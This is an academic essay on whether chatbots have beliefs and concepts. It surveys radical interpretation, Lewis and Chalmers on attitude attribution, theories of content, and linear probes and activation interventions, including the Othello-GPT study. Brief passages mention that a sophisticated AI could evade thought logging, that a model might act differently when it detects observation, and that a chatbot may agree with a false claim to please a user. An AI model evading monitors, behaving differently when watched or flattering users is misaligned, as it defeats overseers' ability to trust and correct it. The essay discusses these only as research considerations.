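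If every answer shows what the chatbot holds true, it holds both that Canberra is the capital and that Sydney is. If only the first answer counts, the interpreter needs a reason to discard the others. Anyone who reads English can see that the second was part of a game and the third may have been an attempt to please, but a radical interpreter cannot yet read the instructions. And if she says that the chatbot was only pretending, she assumes that it understood the instruction to pretend, so she relies on its linguistic competence before she applies charity.

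People also say things they don't hold true when they are being ironic, acting or teasing a friend. This gives some support to Dummett's doubts about this kind of evidence. But the interpreter can usually find other evidence about people. An actor goes home after the play, and someone who says "Lovely weather" in a storm still takes an umbrella. A chatbot that only exchanges text has no comparable behaviour for the interpreter to observe.

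She might look for pretence by counting how many of the chatbot's answers change. The instruction to play a contestant probably changes its answers to thousands of questions, whereas a change of mind about Australia should affect only a few. But an instruction to answer carefully could also change thousands of answers, and she could not tell which instruction made the chatbot pretend without reading them.

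Training also affects what counts as holding true. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a belief is faulty if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with merely imagining something false. Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. A base model that continues a list of wrong quiz answers with another wrong answer may therefore be doing what its training rewarded. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model may have no beliefs, but that post-training can turn some of its states into beliefs if human raters reward truthful answers.

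On this view, the answer "Canberra" could express a belief when an assistant gives it but not when the base model does. Davidson's interpreter could not tell from that answer alone which model she was dealing with. Knowing the training history would not fully settle the matter either, because raters also reward helpfulness and may have found an agreeable "Sydney" helpful. Hofweber and colleagues also propose reading the strength of a model's belief from its next-token probabilities. The interpreter would then have a number in place of each answer, but she would still have to decide which of the three conversations to take it from.

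Now suppose that the chatbot says "Sydney" in every conversation. It may have a false belief about Australia, or it may use "capital" to mean a country's largest city. If it also answers "Toronto" for Canada and "Istanbul" for Turkey, the second explanation is more charitable. If it says that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney, the first looks better. Dummett worried that if a word's meaning depends on everything a speaker holds true, there is no principled way to tell a dispute about meaning from one about fact. Asking a person "What do you mean by 'capital'?" often helps, but a chatbot's reply would only be more text to interpret.

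Charity may even favour the wrong contents. The interpreter matched "Piove" with rain, but a text-only chatbot's circumstances consist almost entirely of text. It tends to write "It is raining" after prompts that mention umbrellas and wet streets, whatever the weather. This sentence would often be false if interpreted as being about the weather, but nearly always true if interpreted as being about the words in the prompt. We can rule out the second interpretation because we know what "raining" means in English, but that tells us about the sentence, not about the chatbot's own states. If a model received pictures from a camera, the interpreter could also compare its sentences with what the camera shows.

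Davidson's principle of charity presupposes a subject that holds sentences true. The interpreter does not decide in advance what any word means, so the principle can be applied without presupposing that a chatbot has the concept CAPITAL. The method might therefore help explain which concepts a speaker has, but it cannot explain how a model comes to understand language at all.

### When a lookup table gives the same answers

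Suppose Ned Block's machine, which looks up all its replies in a giant database, gave the same answers as the chatbot in every possible conversation. Davidson's interpreter would have to attribute the same meanings and beliefs to both.

Grzankowski (2024) discusses the example in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski thinks such tests work for children only because psychologists already know a good deal about children. If a child correctly predicts where someone with a false belief will look for cookies, we can infer that she reasons much as adults do, because evolution and the study of brains give us grounds to expect similar processes in children and adults. We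 have no such grounds for a language model, which has also learned from far more text than any child reads.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators varied who was present and what Hans could see, and found that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to unintended cues in people's behaviour. Further observation of behaviour was enough to expose that mistake, but it would not be enough for Block's machine, which stores a suitable reply for every test an examiner could set in conversation. Grzankowski concludes that intelligence depends on how a system carries out a task, and that researchers therefore need to look inside the system.

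Flexibility alone would not satisfy Grzankowski. In an example he takes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts to answer in their place. It follows no script, yet it does not seem to know English. Bender and Koller suggest that the octopus probably does not comprehend that the signals have meanings. Grzankowski thinks this standard is too demanding, because it sounds like requiring the octopus to be an intelligent language user in order to be one. He calls this "too tight a circle to get us very far." He asks instead whether a system handles its signals as it does because of what they mean. This question does not assume comprehension, but an observer needs a theory of what gives signals inside the system their meanings to answer it.

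### Everyday evidence for belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that looking inside is unnecessary. They start from what anyone can observe in a conversation with ChatGPT, and argue roughly as follows:

1. If we ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it.
2. Whoever understands a question in English knows what the words mean. Whoever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whoever knows something also believes it.
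3. Answering a question is an action, and actions come with intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. They do not think lookup tables undermine this conclusion, because they treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Similarly, they argue, the mere possibility of a mindless system that talks like ChatGPT does not weaken the evidence that ChatGPT understands us.

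Cappelen and Dever also imagine someone called Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They find his position hard to take seriously, since teachers give tests because correct answers show what students know. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. A reliable source of information does not have to know anything, so Adam's position is more reasonable than it sounds.

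Jones's case also differs from ChatGPT's because we know from independent experience of murders how seldom innocent people end up in his position. We have no similar record of chatbots that talked like ChatGPT and were found, on other grounds, to understand or not to understand what they said. Cappelen and Dever could reply that they ask for no more evidence than we do in everyday life, where we take people to understand us without studying their brains. But, as Grzankowski points out, with people we can rely on what we know about other people.

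Grzankowski gives everyday judgements more weight in a later paper, *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues 2025). He and his co-authors argue that our habit of attributing mental states to chatbots is defeasible evidence, which counts unless something defeats it. They limit this to states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which they assume require relatively little of a system, and are more cautious about consciousness. They use a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had written to a pen pal all our lives, we would be sure that he had a mind without ever having seen him, and it would be arbitrary to change our view only because he turned out to be a machine.

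One possible defeater is that a model's success does not carry over to similar tasks. A tutor who learns that her best arithmetic student does no better than chance on other teachers' tests will suspect that he memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that an isolated failure often has another explanation. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and so lack direct access to its letters. Similarly, most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

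The chatbot might have had a lapse of this kind when it answered "Sydney" under pressure from the user. If so, a single wrong answer gives us little reason to stop attributing the belief we attributed based on the first conversation. We would have much better reason to doubt that the chatbot had a settled belief about Australia if it gave way whenever a user pushed it on any topic.

Everyday evidence may therefore support attributing beliefs to a chatbot. It cannot explain the chatbot's understanding, because Cappelen and Dever already assume in their first premise that ChatGPT understands the question. Anyone who denies that premise will want support for it that does not depend on reading ChatGPT's replies as answers.

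### All the physical facts about Karl

David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave the interpreter far more to work with. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to come to know a man called Karl and already know everything about him as a physical system. The problem is to solve for the last three of these from the first:

- P: the physical facts about Karl, including his inner parts, his history and how he would behave in other circumstances
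- Aₒ: his beliefs and desires, as we would express them in our language
- Aₖ: his beliefs and desires, as he would express them in his own
- M: the meanings of his sentences

In these terms, Davidson's interpreter starts with Karl's beliefs in Aₖ, because the sentences that Karl holds true express what he believes in his own language. Lewis starts with P, which includes no description of his attitudes. For example, P includes the fact that Karl's fingers move along certain paths, but not that he is signing a cheque. McDowell doubted that anyone could make sense of speech from such a description. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that question, not as a practical method.

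Six principles constrain the solution:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life so far.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves.
- Truthfulness: he tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to do the same.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive people or keep a secret.
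- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis takes these principles from common sense. He thinks that for nearly every human being, some assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings will more or less satisfy the principles. Nothing guarantees this for a chatbot. If no assignment came close, we would conclude that the chatbot had no beliefs and meant nothing by its words. So Lewis's starting point, unlike Davidson's first step, does not assume that there is a speaker to interpret.

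The additional facts could also help with the three conversations. Lewis (1983) argues in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that we should use a single scheme to interpret Karl and others of his kind across different times and circumstances. He compares Karl to a pocket calculator. If a hardware state normally means that a number is stored in register 17, it still means that in a defective calculator where it does not do its usual job. Suppose a pattern of activations normally leads the chatbot to answer "Canberra", and the pattern is still present when the chatbot plays the contestant, but another process changes the answer. The best scheme might then attribute to the chatbot the belief that Canberra is the capital in both conversations.

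A chatbot's kind is less clear. It could be all copies with the same weights, all assistants built from one base model, or language models in general. Lewis admits that such choices can lead to conflicting interpretations, and that Karl's attitudes are then indeterminate. We could attribute to Karl only what the best interpretations agree on or, more boldly, everything that any of them assigns to him.

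Adding the inner facts to P does not by itself exclude the lookup table. The six principles relate attitudes mainly to behaviour, to what the subject senses and to each other, so a table that behaved like the chatbot might satisfy them equally well. The 1983 version does better, because Lewis thinks the scheme should identify attitudes with particular physical states. A table with a separate entry for every conversation has no obvious candidate for the belief that Canberra is the capital, just as a speaker with a separate state for each of Evans's hundred sentences has no state for a single name.

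Whether Lewis's method presupposes linguistic competence depends mostly on charity. In the version of charity he prefers, Karl should have roughly the beliefs that our own ways of learning would produce from his evidence. For a text-only chatbot, this evidence is its training text and prompts, which appear in P as sequences of tokens. If we had received those tokens without knowing any language, we would probably not have formed beliefs about Australia. If we had read them as English, we would certainly have learned that Canberra is the capital, but using charity this way assumes that the chatbot has our linguistic competence, which is what we wanted to explain.

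A defender of Lewis could reply that we should work out the chatbot's understanding and its evidence together, just as Davidson's interpreter works out meaning and belief together. That would be fair if the other principles supplied enough constraints. Rationalization supplies many for Karl, because he walks, eats and reaches for things as well as talking. A text-only chatbot only produces tokens, so rationalization constrains its interpretation less. If it could also see Canberra through a camera or steer a vehicle there, Lewis's interpreter could start from evidence that does not depend on anyone being able to read.

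### Logging a model's attitudes

Lewis's task is imaginary for humans because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers thinks it is more realistic for AI systems, since researchers can know a network's structure, weights and activations nearly completely. He proposes to start from these computational facts and any relevant facts about the environment, and solve for the system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals.

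Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system records an AI system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A complete log may be impossible, because someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active attitudes or the most significant ones. An extended log could also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it. He expects thought logging to take decades to develop and warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

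He also has an answer to the three conversations. If a model's verdict depends on how people prompt it, he would say that it makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. This works best for the third conversation, where the user's insistence may have changed the chatbot's judgement. It fits the second less well, because a person who says "Sydney" while playing a contestant has not changed her mind.

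To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers is willing to work with generalized attitudes, a notion broad enough that even a thermostat could represent the current temperature and have the goal of reaching another. With requirements this low, a log need not presuppose linguistic competence. But whoever builds the log must still decide whether a given state of the model represents the capital of Australia or only the word "Canberra", and Lewis's principles do not settle this for a text-only model. To settle it, Chalmers relies on theories of how mental states get their content, and he acknowledges that nobody has a complete one.

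### Belief or mere acceptance

Even if a log had the right contents, it could list the wrong attitudes. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers who study only a model's internal states cannot tell whether it believes something or merely accepts it. They take this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A traveller may believe that her ferry leaves at nine but plan as if it left at half past eight, because missing it would ruin her holiday. If little depended on catching the ferry, she would plan for nine.

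Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. But both can influence what a system does, occur across many topics and be reasonably coherent. An internal state could therefore pass the usual tests for belief and still be acceptance. A probe that predicts whether a model treats a sentence as true does not distinguish the two, and Friedman and Duede think constructing a dataset that did would be a research project in itself. They propose testing behaviour while varying the model's training or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains.

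They support this with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produces narrower signals only when they watched the fish catch it. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism inside the fish that they would not have known to look for without observing its behaviour.

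This does not conflict with Grzankowski's argument. Behaviour alone could not reveal that a system is a perfect lookup table, and Friedman and Duede claim only that internal evidence is insufficient without behaviour. They also point out that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Such a model would fall under the exception for deception in Lewis's manifestation principle, and an interpreter would need more than its answers to find out what it believes.

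A researcher could apply their proposal to the question about Australia. She could ask the chatbot to plan a school trip to the country's parliament and see whether it books a hotel in Canberra or Sydney. She could tell it that a mistake would cost the school a lot of money, to see whether higher stakes change its choice. She could also show it a page from the parliament's website, to see whether it responds to evidence. If it agreed with a user who said "Sydney" but always booked hotels in Canberra, that would suggest that it merely accepted the user's claim for the sake of the conversation.

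The warning about money raises the stakes only if the chatbot understands it, and the evidence on the website likewise works as evidence only if the chatbot understands it. The test therefore assumes the chatbot's linguistic competence, which is a problem for studying its concepts but not its beliefs.

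## Theories that derive content from causes, functions or structure

A researcher who wants to study a chatbot's concepts, and not only its beliefs, needs an account of content that does not start from the chatbot's understanding of English. Philosophers have worked for several decades on theories that might supply one, which try to explain how a state of a brain or a machine can be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that, to avoid circularity, the relation that makes a state about something must not itself involve states that already have meaning.

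A theory that followed this rule would deny premise 1 of the circularity argument. It would also be the best candidate for a full-blooded account, because it would say what it is to have a content without assuming that anyone grasps that content. Dummett might still have objected, because he wanted understanding to show in use, and a state's causes and history need not show in anything a speaker does.

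Suppose one pattern of activations appears whenever a model processes the word "Paris". We can call it the Paris state without assuming that it is about Paris. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories of what makes an internal state about something, and argue that language models meet a central condition of each. They think this is strong evidence that models represent the world, though they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

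### What the Paris state carries information about

Smoke carries information about fire because there is rarely smoke without it. The philosopher Fred Dretske stated the idea as a probability. A state s carries the information that p if and only if s makes p certain under background conditions k that do not make p certain by themselves:

P(p | s, k) = 1 and P(p | k) < 1

Other theorists ask only that s make p more likely than it was before, so that P(p | s) > P(p).

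Goldstein and Levinstein argue that probes show that language models meet this condition. If a probe, which is a classifier given only the model's activations, can tell what the text describes, the activations carry that information. Their main example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose activations reveal the position on the board. Jerry Fodor also required representations to have causal powers, and the Othello model's moves change when researchers alter those activations.

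Choosing p is harder for the Paris state. When a cat walks into view, a person's visual state makes it likely that a cat is there. The Paris state makes it almost certain that the word "Paris" has just occurred in the text, but it doesn't make it likely that Paris is nearby. If p is instead the fact that Paris is the capital of France, no state of the model can carry this information, by Dretske's condition or by the weaker one. The fact has been true for as long as the model has existed, so its probability is 1 whatever state the model is in.

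Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the worry that models respond only to text. The first is that causal chains can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes activations in a model. The second is that a state can represent something that does not cause it. A drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, and the reading represents the storm.

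These replies show that the state could be about the city, but not why it should be about the city rather than the word, which is a nearer and more reliable cause. Williams (2025) adds in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that words often occur far from what they stand for, because people write about absent, past and fictional things.

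Fodor chose between rival causes of a concept by asking which depends on the other. Zebras and painted mules can both cause thoughts with the concept ZEBRA, but the mules do so only because zebras do, so the concept is about zebras. For the Paris state, this test seems to favour the word over the city. If people started using "Paris" as a name for Lyon tomorrow, the word would still produce the state in an existing model, but the city we now call Paris would not. A defender of the city could answer that we should look at how the state arose, since without the city nobody would have written the texts from which the model learned.

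A better reply compares text with light. A cat affects the brain only through light on the retina, yet we don't say that the visual state is about light. One reason is that very different patterns of light produce the same state, and the cat is what they have in common. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku which found that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese. If "Paris", "the French capital" and the Chinese name all produce the Paris state, that state does not covary with any single string. A sceptic can still say that these strings share a pattern of use and that the state responds to that pattern.

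Covariation also can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is FLY-OR-BEE, and the frog is never mistaken. Similarly, if stories about Paris, Texas also produce the Paris state, that state would be about either place, and the model could never mistake one for the other.

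### What training selected the state to do

Teleological theories allow for error by appealing to function. They hold that a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, which is determined by its history. Frogs and toads catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents things of that kind because evolution selected it for responding to them. Shea, as Williams explains, looks instead at why the snapping persisted. It persisted because the small dark things were usually flies, or food, so on this account a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake.

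Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive. Changes to weights aren't random, as mutations are, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference because both processes set a standard of success and failure.

But pre-training may set a standard that has nothing to do with cities. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that then completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but it has predicted the next word correctly, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

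Grindrod makes the point with an artificial language whose words stand for nothing. A model could learn to predict and write text in this language, even though the text would not be about anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means to predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Williams accepts that this is possible. A model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Grindrod's example does not rule this out, since many patterns in human writing come from the things people write about. But the reply shows only that a model could represent the world. If a model could predict equally well by keeping track of which words go together, pre-training would not favour a method that keeps track of cities.

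Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on post-training instead. If human raters prefer true answers, training favours states that help the model give them. Williams agrees that post-training can give a model tasks for which truth matters. The Paris state probably formed during pre-training, but a state's function can depend on why it persisted as well as why it first appeared.

This is the best reply to the objection, but it changes what the theory explains. Raters prefer "Warsaw" because they understand the answer and know something about Poland. The theory can use their understanding without assuming that the model has any, so its explanation of the model's competence is not circular. But it must also explain what gives the raters' thoughts their content. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that evolution and learning do this, which would complete the explanation if their theory works for people.

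Giving a model a camera would not settle whether its internal states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It has much richer data than a language model, but its training still rewards it only for matching a recording.

### Three cities and a table of distances

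On structural theories, states represent things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, as on a map. There must be a way f of pairing states with things such that, for any states a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

where R is a relation among the states and S is a relation among the things. For example, R could be closeness in the network and S closeness on the ground.

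Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-3, a text-only model, was given examples pairing names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes. It could then predict codes for blues, which suggests that it had learned how the colours are related. For the Paris state, they point out that the step from "France" to "Paris" in a model's activation space is similar to the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo".

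But structure alone does not determine what a state is about. Suppose a model has three states, A, B and C, and the distances between them match those between Paris, Lyon and Marseille, but also those between three cities in Japan. The table gives straight-line distances to the nearest hundred kilometres.

| States | Distance in the model | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | Paris to Lyon: 400 km | Tokyo to Osaka: 400 km |
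| B and C | 3 | Lyon to Marseille: 300 km | Osaka to Hiroshima: 300 km |
| A and C | 7 | Paris to Marseille: 700 km | Tokyo to Hiroshima: 700 km |

We can replace every French name with a Japanese one without changing any number in the table, so the structure doesn't determine whether A is about Paris or Tokyo. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone doesn't determine content, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

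Adding a few hundred European cities to the example would leave no set of Japanese cities that fits, but this helps only if we limit which relations count. If any relation will do, we can pair each city with a coin and say that two coins are "4 apart" when their cities are 400 km apart. The coins then have the same structure as the cities, wherever we put the coins. Williams traces this difficulty back at least to the mathematician Max Newman, who wrote about it in 1928.

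Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must respond to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations among the things the states correspond to. In rats, certain brain cells respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this pattern of joint activity to find the shortest way to a goal, so the rat gets there sooner if the pattern matches the layout of its surroundings.

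What counts as success is less clear for a language model. Suppose our model answers "400 km" when asked for the distance between Paris and Lyon. The number would be equally correct for Tokyo and Osaka. We count it as a success about France because we know what the question means in English.

A model might instead exploit a match between its states and patterns in the use of city names. These patterns partly mirror geography, so the states could match the map only as a side effect. Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the patterns and geography differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". A researcher could adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the common word pairs, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean making likely words more probable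 for a base model, and producing more true answers for a model that raters have rewarded for truth.

### Whether a conceptual role reaches the world

Conceptual-role theories derive content from the part a state plays in reasoning. The Paris state might count as the concept PARIS because it helps the model get from "Ana is in Paris" to "Ana is in France". Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, explains the idea with the chess bishop, which is the piece that moves and captures along diagonals and does not stand for anything outside the game. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models can learn such roles from text. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world.

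Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Fodor's related condition that representations must lead to one another in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. In one study, researchers asked GPT-4 whether objects in short stories counted as mops. Its answers, like people's, depended more on an object's physical structure and how someone used it than on why someone made it.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested whether a language model's probabilities can be used to tell if one sentence follows from another. An earlier theory predicted that they could, assuming that people avoid redundancy. Someone who has written that Ana is in Paris has little reason to add that she is in France. The probabilities did predict entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. Models therefore learn something about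 entailment, though not for the reason the theory gave.

Deriving content from roles within a network raises the same problem as deriving it from distances. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something else must connect ours to the actual world. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's version of the theory included links to the senses and to behaviour, which text-only models lack in any straightforward form. They also mention the problem of holism. If every connection contributes to content, learning one new fact about Paris might change one's concept of Paris.

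The best reply extends the role beyond the system, to what Block calls a "long-arm" role. Suppose that a model books train tickets, and that whenever its Paris state is active during a booking, the passenger ends up in Paris. An observer could discover this by watching the passengers, without reading a word. The railway's staff and computers would have to handle the word "Paris" correctly, but the observer would not need to assume that the model understood it. The pattern connects the state to the city, whereas a bishop in chess has no such connection to anything. But it does not show that the state had that content before the model had access to a booking system.

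### Externalism without human speakers

Some theories set conditions that only people seem able to meet. Kripke's theory, for example, requires a speaker who uses a name to have a certain intention. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) want to keep externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings, but remove the features specific to humans.

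Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550. Her bank tells her that the number measures her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. The calculations inside the network do not explain this, but its history might. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same network could have learned to judge people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever therefore start from the idea that SmartCredit's causal history gives its output its content. They adapt Kripke's theory by looking for a more abstract version of the way people anchor a name to its bearer.

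There may be several ways to derive content from causes, functions or structure. One proposal is to choose among them by favouring theories of content that give the interpreter knowledge. This principle calls for caution, because a listener could learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain", even though the frog is not talking about the weather.

If their approach works, a model's lack of human intentions no longer rules out its having content. But we still have to decide whether that content is about the world or the training data. SmartCredit's training rewarded it for agreeing with assessors, so its output of 550 for Lucie could be about how creditworthy she is or about how an assessor would have scored her.

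Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank answers that it means nothing in particular. An account that relies on the assessors' scores applies most directly to the final output, because nobody scored the numbers in between. The same is true of the Paris state, because raters judge only a model's answers. To attribute content to that state, the theory must also explain how content extends from the answers to the states that produce them.

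### Degrees of grounding

Lyre distinguishes three kinds of grounding, each of which comes in degrees, so he thinks we should not expect a yes-or-no answer. Functional grounding comes from roles within a system, social grounding from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding from contact with the world. In his view, language models have decent functional grounding and weak social grounding. Their causal grounding is indirect, because it depends on the people who wrote the training text. He concludes that models already understand language in an elementary sense.

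Lyre illustrates causal grounding with a man called Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with a radio, a telephone, and unlimited books and newspapers without pictures. Lyre considers this situation essentially the same as a language model's. We could then give Papageno pictures or video, then direct perception of the world, and finally the ability to move around and act in it. Each step makes his causal grounding more direct, and Lyre sees no sharp line between indirect and direct grounding.

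Degrees of grounding are useful for comparing a chatbot with a robot, but less useful for explaining how understanding begins. We easily accept that Papageno could learn about Paris from his books because we imagine that he can read them. But our question about the model corresponds to how he could have learned to read in that room. Degrees of grounding also don't settle whether the Paris state represents the city or the word, since it could be connected indirectly to the city and directly to the word.

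### Picking out the city

All four kinds of theory can state their conditions without mentioning meaning, but a researcher who applies them usually begins by reading the prompts. She notices that a pattern appears with prompts about Paris, then asks whether it covaries with the city or mirrors the city's relations to other places. An observer who knew all the physical facts but no English would find many other things in the pattern's history, including keyboards, web servers and the habits of people who type. The researcher singles out the city because she knows what "Paris" means.

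Coelho Mollo and Millière reject some other accounts of how representations connect to the world because those accounts presuppose the content they are supposed to explain. Cojocariu (2026) agrees with this criticism in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, although he thinks the problem of grounding a model's states remains unsolved. A theory that doesn't presuppose content can still rely on it when someone applies the theory.

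An interpreter's knowledge of English is harmless if it only suggests a hypothesis about what a model's state represents, and evidence that an observer without English could check then confirms it, such as where the passengers get off the train. If her reading of the text also decides which cause determines the content, she has given the state the meaning of an English word, and the theory has not explained why the state is about Paris.

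Suppose she mistakenly thinks "Paris" is the English name for Lyon. When she tests for covariation, she will find that the state appears with texts she takes to be about Lyon, so she won't notice her mistake. A structural test could reveal it, because the state's distances from the states for Marseille and Geneva would not fit Lyon's place on the map. But this would work only if she had read "Marseille" and "Geneva" correctly.

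## Probes and interventions: reading concepts and beliefs from activations

A researcher may suspect that a pattern of activations is about Paris, or that a model takes some sentence to be true. She can test this by training a probe to predict the property from the activations, or by changing the activations and observing what the model does. Both methods give numbers that anyone can check. But she chose and labelled the sentences, so some of the content in her result may come from her rather than from the model.

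### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probability rises as an activation moves in that direction.

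Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. For the activation (1.5, 1), the total is 2, and the probe gives a probability of 0.88. For (−0.5, 1), the total is −2, and the probability is 0.12.

To train a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". She labels each sentence true or false and records an activation for it. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. She tests the probe on sentences left out of the training set. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

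A high probe score shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe might even compute the property from traces of the input that the activations preserve. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and comparing the scores.

### Changing an activation

An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activation and lets the model carry on from there:

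x′ = x + αw

In the small example, adding −0.8 times the weights turns (1.5, 1) into (−0.1, 1.8), and the probe's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. That drop follows from the arithmetic, but how the rest of the network will respond is an open question. If the direction carries the content the researcher attributes to it, the model's output should change in the way expected from that content.

The direction that classifies best may not be the one the model uses. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why with the example of a network that represents truth along one direction and another property along a direction that is not perpendicular to it. A probe trained in the usual way will adjust its weights to cancel interference from the other property, and so will miss the truth direction. They propose a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation for false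 statements from the average for true ones. Probes built this way classified new statements about as well as other probes did, and their directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

### A network that had seen only Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers did not give it the rules or a description of the board.

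After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% with random weights. Li and colleagues showed that the network had not simply memorised games by training another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still chose an illegal move in only 0.02% of cases.

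They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on a random network. More complex, nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on a random network. So most of the nonlinear probes' success came from the network's training rather than the power of the probe.

Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They compared the network's next predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. They repeated this with boards that no legal game could produce. The network cannot have learned from its training games what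 follows such boards, but it averaged 0.06 errors on them, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions.

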